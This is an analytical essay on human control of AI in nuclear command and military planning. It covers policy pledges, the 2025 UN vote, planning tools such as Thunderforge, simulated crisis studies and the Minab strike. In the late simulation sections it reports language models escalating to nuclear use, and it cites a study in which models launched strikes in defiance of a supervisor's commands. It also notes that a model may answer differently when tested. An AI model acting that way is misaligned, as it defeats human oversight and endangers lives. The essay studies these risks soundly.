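The 2022 joint paper is stricter than most because it covers "informing" a decision. Warning data, intelligence and the list of available attacks all inform a president, so on a plain reading people must take part in producing them. But the three governments did not say which actions are critical, and an officer who forwards a computer's summary without checking it is arguably involved. In 2023 the State Department put nearly the same sentence, with "should" in place of "will", into the first version of a declaration on military AI, but the current version omits it.

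Biden and Xi agreed to less, because they only "affirmed the need" for human control, which is weaker than saying that states "will maintain" it, and their understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is recorded in the two governments' accounts of their meeting, which describe no procedures for putting it into practice. However, it did include China. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it "a valuable first step". Scharre and Depp, both defence analysts, had argued for such a statement earlier in 2024, before the meeting.

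The defence authorisation act for 2025, which Congress passed a month later, deals with what happens after a president has decided. Under the act, American policy is that AI must not compromise the need for human action in carrying out the president's order. Launch crews turning their keys would satisfy this requirement even if AI had written the president's entire briefing.

Russia's position is less clear. Its statement comes from a report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. The report also mentions strict oversight by the country's top leaders and calls the approach "an immutable constant". In the passage, Russia describes what it says it already does, but does not say that a person must approve each launch. A leader who switched Perimeter to its reported automatic mode could therefore still claim to have played the decisive role.

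### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

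In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members "demand" human control over the whole command system, whether or not it contains AI. They only "urge" the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. Governments may report voluntarily on their safeguards, as far as national security allows, and the Assembly cannot enforce any of these provisions.

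The resolution also takes note of the pledges by the United States, France, Britain and China, though the first three voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation said it opposed a broader resolution on military AI in committee because it feared a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The same fear may explain its vote on nuclear command. Britain and France were not among the five countries that opposed the broader text, so they presumably had a more specific objection to the nuclear resolution, perhaps to its demand for control over entire systems or its repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons.

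ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes the resolution as a cautious step and argues that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states will limit it. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026, but no new vote result seems to be public yet.

### A human decision made from software

Suppose a program merges satellite and radar data and reports, with 96 per cent confidence, that twelve missiles are heading for a country's silos. A second program estimates that the country would lose two-thirds of its land-based missiles if it waited. It also drafts three possible attacks and recommends the smallest. A third program condenses all this into half a page. Officers read the page, see nothing wrong and pass it to the president, who has four minutes to decide. She chooses the smallest attack, and launch crews turn their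 keys.

An intruder had fed false data into the radar network. The satellites had detected nothing, but the first program gave their data too little weight, and the half-page summary omitted the discrepancy.

The president made the decision, so her government kept a promise like the one Biden and Xi made. The crews acted on her order, which satisfies a rule like the one Congress adopted. Her government could even claim to have met the 2022 standard, because officers read the briefing before she did. A critic could reply that reading a summary did not give the officers control over the information in it, but nobody has the authority to decide who is right.

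Kimball describes a similar danger, in which a president short of time receives a menu of responses "devised by algorithms". The president in the example could refuse all three attacks, but the menu did not list waiting, and she had no way to know that the evidence for an attack was disputed.

The officers who caught the false alarm of November 1979 could compare NORAD's display with direct sensor data. Software that merges all the data into one picture can remove discrepancies between sources before anyone notices them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that combining data in this way may give leaders "false confidence".

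### What Washington rescinded, and what Congress may add

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 is dated 24 October 2024, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). EPIC notes that an accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI. One prohibition barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

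Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which ended the nuclear prohibition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the memorandum outdated and objects generally to "ideological mandates", but does not argue for automating nuclear decisions. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Its classified annex may contain a replacement, but outsiders cannot assess it. The White House also ordered a new policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems, and that policy could restore the prohibition.

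The other American commitments remain. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal the policy that Congress adopted in 2024, and the administration told the treaty conference in 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop. But Congress's policy covers only the execution of an order, and the report to the conference contained no instructions to agencies. The 2024 framework did, and also covered the information that reaches a president. Its removal supports Kimball's complaint that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate".

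The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed turning the policy into a prohibition in its defence bill for 2027. According to Liang, the bill would ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Including "detonation" presumably extends the ban to weapons already on their way or in position. It would still apply only to the final decision, so the president in the example could have launched without breaking it.

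The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Kimball wants such a ban to cover both selecting targets for war plans and designing new strikes during a war. It would apply at an earlier stage, when a mistake can affect every option a president later sees. But planners have used computers to rank targets since SIOP-62, so a law would have to distinguish AI from ordinary damage calculations. A total ban might also prevent planners from using AI to find errors, such as a hospital near an aim point. It might be easier to defend a requirement that people be able to reconstruct and justify the choice of each target without the software.

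### How far AI has entered nuclear operations

Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Some work on nuclear uses continues, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattacks.

By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) states that nuclear-armed states are "rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations". The newsletter, which appeals for donations, offers little evidence for this claim. Kimball gives more in his speech, where he quotes Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM. Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to interpret large amounts of data. He was describing his response to a Pentagon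 drive for an "AI-first" workforce, so he had reason to emphasize progress. In the quoted passage, he does not say that AI assesses missile warnings or chooses targets.

Scharre and Depp are probably right about systems built for nuclear operations. But intelligence tools bought for conventional wars could inform a president during a nuclear crisis. Kimball also reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command networks. The president's briefing could therefore include AI output even if no official had decided to put AI in a nuclear system.

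### Could AI give a president more time?

AI could also help leaders avoid a mistaken launch. CSET reported that one theme of a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates in Rome was that AI might help prevent nuclear war by supporting human decisions. Faster analysis could leave more time to decide. In the earlier timeline for missiles from the Soviet Union, software that cut the officers' checking and briefing from five minutes to two would give the president about six minutes to decide instead of three.

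Better analysis could also reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. Over a million days, the system would produce about 100 false alarms and one real alarm, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that share would rise to about 9 per cent. Even then, a president who launched on such an alarm would probably be starting a war by mistake.

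The share of alarms that are real also depends on politics. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, about 91 per cent of the old system's alarms and 99 per cent of the new one's would be real. Nobody can measure that chance, even with better sensors, so someone still has to judge whether an attack makes sense, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

Faster processing may not give the president more time to decide. Kimball expects it to allow a higher tempo of operations, which could make human oversight harder. AI that tracked submarines or mobile missiles could be more dangerous, because those weapons allow leaders to wait before launching. A government that feared losing them might launch earlier or build more weapons.

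A government can gain more time to decide by changing its plans. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), from the July meeting, calls on states to lower alert levels, "extend decision time" and move away from launch on warning. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that the declaration also says an automated system should never make the final launch decision. Cutting three minutes from a briefing would help a president who had to decide before impact, but being able to wait safely for confirmation would give the president much more time.

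### Making human control testable

The major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put the principle of a human in the loop into practice, Kimball says. He proposes three kinds of safeguard besides the targeting ban:

- Governments would build "firebreaks" into command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use until a person approved it.
- They would keep the AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority.
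- They would report regularly to a standing group of international experts on the AI in their command systems and what they had done to reduce the risks.

A physical gap is easier to inspect than a program, which engineers can change overnight. The gap would stop a faulty warning program from launching missiles by itself. It would have made no difference in the example, though, because the president ordered the launch based on false information.

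Checking another country's compliance would be difficult. Kimball notes that satellites and other remote means could help verify a freeze on missile launchers. These methods cannot show how software ranks a president's options. Inspectors would need access to command centres and computer code, and that access could reveal how to disable the system. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports a call for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, but inspectors would need a precise definition of "reckless". Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for cooperative agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards. Countries could begin by exchanging descriptions of their rules and test methods, without giving each other access to the systems.

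Each government could test its own people more thoroughly than it could inspect a rival's software. Examiners could plant a false attack in an exercise and record whether officers noticed it was false, whether they could reach the original sensor data, and whether the briefing included the option to wait. They could then repeat the exercise with the AI switched off to see whether the staff could still do their jobs.

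Measuring a team's failure rate would take many such tests. If a team caught 20 out of 20 planted attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 tests without a miss. Warning crews could do that many in simulators over a few years, but a president could not.

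## AI that drafts military plans and recommends escalation, 2024–2026

Commanders of conventional forces are starting to get software like the program in the example that drafted three nuclear attacks for the president. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combines Scale's software agents with Anduril's Lattice platform and a language model from Microsoft, and that the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first. A language model is trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, which allows it to answer questions and write plans.

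Thunderforge is intended to help develop campaigns, allocate resources across a whole theatre of war and assess strategy, according to Defense One (2025). MeriTalk reports that its agents would also simulate wargames and refine courses of action, the complete plans that a staff gives a commander to choose from. No test results seem to be public. Air Force experiments give a better idea of how well such tools plan, and simulated crises give some idea of what they might recommend.

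### How software turns intelligence into options

An AI planning system typically works in stages. Software first turns reports, images and databases into a description of where each unit is and what the enemy seems to be doing. Officers add the mission and its limits, such as the fuel available. A language model drafts several courses of action, and a simulator wargames each one against a likely enemy response. The system then scores the results and displays the best plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) surveys work on both drafting and wargaming.

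Human choice can narrow at each stage. Suppose a missile battery on a disputed coast has damaged a supply ship. The system drafts three responses and gives each two scores out of ten, one for military effect and one for avoiding escalation. The figures are invented.

| Response | Military effect | Avoiding escalation | Score if effect counts for 70% | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
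| Strike the battery | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Escort ships and jam the battery's radar | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Hold fire and negotiate | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

If a developer set the weight at 70 per cent, perhaps months earlier and without knowing anything about this coast, the strike ranks first. If the screen has room for only two plans, negotiation is not shown under either weighting. A response the model never drafted, such as asking an ally what its radar detected, has no score. The officer can change the weights or ask for more plans, but only if she knows she can and has the time.

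Simulation results can also mislead, because a plan can win when the simulator leaves out something that would make it fail in a real battle. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, points out that the developers of an earlier system, COA-GPT, gave it extracts from military doctrine but judged its plans by the results of simulated battles, not by whether they followed the doctrine.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

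In 2025 the U.S. Air Force compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The software teams had two weeks to build their tools.

In the second experiment, held in Las Vegas that summer, the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Air University reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to the human planners'. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

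Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 would be unusable. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to read all 300. In practice, therefore, software also has to choose the few plans that the officer sees, and how it ranks the plans matters more than how many it generates.

In the third experiment, in September, machines generated courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans.

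The comparison is between the best of several tools and ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the scenario also involved several services and was of a kind that Air Force training does not usually cover. That probably lowered the human score, although planners also face unfamiliar problems in real wars. The Air Force ran the experiments and reported its own initial results. It is unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

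Breaking Defense reported in September 2025 that the errors in the faulty AI plans were subtler than sending tanks on air missions, and so took more expertise to catch. An official at the experiment concluded that people would have to keep checking plans for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also noted that such models can invent false information.

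A better tool may be harder to supervise. A reviewer who knows that half the plans are bad will read them all carefully, but at 97 per cent validity she sees about 32 sound plans for every faulty one, which encourages automation bias. *MA-Bench* addresses part of this problem by giving no credit for fluent writing. The score it reports to commanders weights errors by severity, and a serious enough error can disqualify a plan.

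### The first crisis simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of what language models recommend in a crisis. In each run, a single model played the leaders of all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

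All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear attack in 0.21 per cent of its actions, which, with eight countries acting every day, came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback chose a nuclear attack in about 7 per cent of its actions.

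In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, through a fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan, then asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts. GPT-4 matched them on ten and the newer GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were not better at imitating the experts.

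The models also responded oddly to instructions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. It may have been acting on the first priority, to protect American lives.

These models are now obsolete, and developers may be able to correct some of the behaviour with small changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that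 calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

Later work has shown that the early results were not fixed properties of language models. But if 50 words can more than halve escalation, a different 50 could presumably increase it, and a commander who sees only the finished recommendation would not know which words the staff had used. The study did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims.

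### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides wrote an assessment, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

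At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent included threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. The models did sometimes reduce the level of violence.

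GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to these differences.

The rules encouraged escalation by awarding territory to whichever side took the more extreme action. A large enough gain won the game, though nuclear combat also destroyed both sides' forces. Harvest of Mars, a history podcast, objects that one scenario equated failing to strike first with "certain destruction", which would give a player who believed it little reason to wait.

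Payne also added accidents, in which the program replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out wars. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The rule was a reasonable way to represent mistakes in war, but the two accidental wars are weak evidence of GPT-5.2's preferences. War on the Rocks considers the study more careful than most of the headlines about it.

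### The same model in different tests

Two studies from August 2026 also included GPT-5.2. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many variations of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a named nuclear-armed country and could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either.

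In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the last move of a game in which only one country had nuclear weapons. Launching them always won the game, and the other side could not retaliate. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics in the prompt.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
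|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single multiple-choice question | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne | A crisis with no deadline | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | A final move that wins without risk | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and another counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). That is still far below 95 per cent, so the rules and the story must explain much of the rest.

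League and Dawson (2026) expected escalation when AI players took over two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they report that the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns.

Models have also accepted defeat rather than launch nuclear weapons. In one of Touchent's scenarios, the nuclear-armed side was certain to lose unless it launched. Claude Opus 4.6 refrained from launching in 10 per cent of runs in English and 57 per cent in Japanese. The language a model reasoned in affected its decision more than the language of the prompt. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless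 of language.

### What a simulation can reveal about an adviser

None of these studies can show how often a real AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. In most of them the model played the leader, but a real adviser would make proposals to people who could reject them. The wars were fictional, so the model's errors had no real consequences. Developers have since replaced several of the models. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) also suggests that a model's answers in a test may not predict its answers in use.

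The evidence on consistency is more useful, because it does not depend on the rules being realistic. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A general who asks only once would get a confident recommendation and could not tell that another run might contradict it.

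Asking a model the same question several times would reveal inconsistent advice, but consistent advice is not necessarily good. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Some variation is also sensible. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the two countries' actual policies.

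The same study shows how a fixed list of options can restrict an adviser. Its list left out consulting allies, sending a private signal and asking for more information. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation. On arms control, where the original options were only to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Four of the study's seven authors work for Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge, though these findings do little to promote it.

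Models that can act as well as advise threaten human control more directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which models launched nuclear strikes in simulations, in defiance of a supervisor's commands. A planning tool that can only display text cannot launch a strike, but it can still influence the decision. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that officials might come to carry out AI advice "with minimal deliberation".

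### Maven and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest known test of AI targeting in the field. Maven, a Palantir system, analyses drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets. It reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

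On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review and reported that Maven had recommended the site of an Iranian school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the findings, but its headline goes further than the evidence, since the officials also named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as causes, along with too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook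 India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not settle what caused the strike. In the earlier hypothetical case, the officer who approved forty targets in five minutes also made the final decision to hit a school. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

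The explanations are compatible. An old database entry could have identified the school as a military site, Maven could have passed the error on, and a depleted staff could have approved the target without looking for a newer image. Human analysts using the same entry might have made the same mistake. The case against Maven would be stronger if the system had ranked the site highly despite newer evidence, or if commanders had let it replace a check that people used to make.

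The public cannot yet tell which of these happened. CNN reported that the military delayed an intelligence review of the strike. An investigation that began in March interviewed service members but has not released its results, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still published nothing by 26 November. The most useful records would show the date of the image that reviewers saw, Maven's recommendation as it appeared on their screens, and the time between that recommendation and the approval.

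Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The added AI check could help if it uses different information from the first program. If 10 target entries were out of date, a check that catches 90% of errors would miss one. But a check that relies on the same old images as the first program may catch none, much as two Patriot batteries with the same kind of equipment confirmed each other's mistake in 2003.

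### How long each approval could take

If one person approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, each target would get about 86 seconds. With twenty reviewers on duty at all times, each target would get about 29 minutes. With only twenty people in total, working 12-hour shifts, ten would be on duty at a time and each target would get about 14 minutes.

Nobody outside the military knows the actual staffing. Officers may also have reviewed many targets weeks earlier, since the United States chose when to begin the war. Those reviews could have been much longer, but the information would have had more time to go out of date.

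Erfan writes that the AI system did work that had once taken human analysts hours. If a thorough review took two hours per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, and finishing in a day would require about 83 people on duty at all times. A command that cuts its staff and speeds up its strikes has in effect decided to spend less time on each target, even if no one gave that order.

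Twenty-nine minutes could be plenty of time to compare a building with a recent photograph, and 86 seconds might be enough to check a tank in an open field. Neither is enough if there is no recent photograph, or if the reviewer lacks the authority to delay the strike while someone gets one.

### More options than the SIOP, or less time to question them

American presidents waited years for war plans that included options for smaller attacks, whereas the DASH tools drafted courses of action in under a minute. Nuclear plans are much harder to draft, and lawyers and planners would still have to review each one. But software could plausibly help planners rearrange weapons and timings faster when a president asks to spare a city or a country.

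AI planning could also make leaders less dependent on a single group of officers. Neither the Kaiser in 1914 nor Kennedy in 1961 had an independent way to check what officers told him about changing a plan. A civilian staff with its own planning tool could have tested those claims. This seems to be the best argument for AI planning, and it applies mainly before a crisis, when people have time to find the tool's mistakes.

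The argument is weaker during a crisis. A president with four minutes cannot question a new plan, however well it suits the situation, and may not know whether the same program would recommend something different if run again. Having many options is not much reassurance either, because three hundred machine-made plans could be as similar as the thousands of variations in SIOP-63 if they all came from one model, one database and one definition of success.

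A better measure would be how many different purposes the plans serve and whether the list always includes the option to wait. Designers could easily add that option to every display. It would be harder to give leaders the thorough knowledge of the options that Kissinger wanted every new president to have. He had in mind a short list that stayed the same for years, but software can replace the whole list while the president is still reading it.
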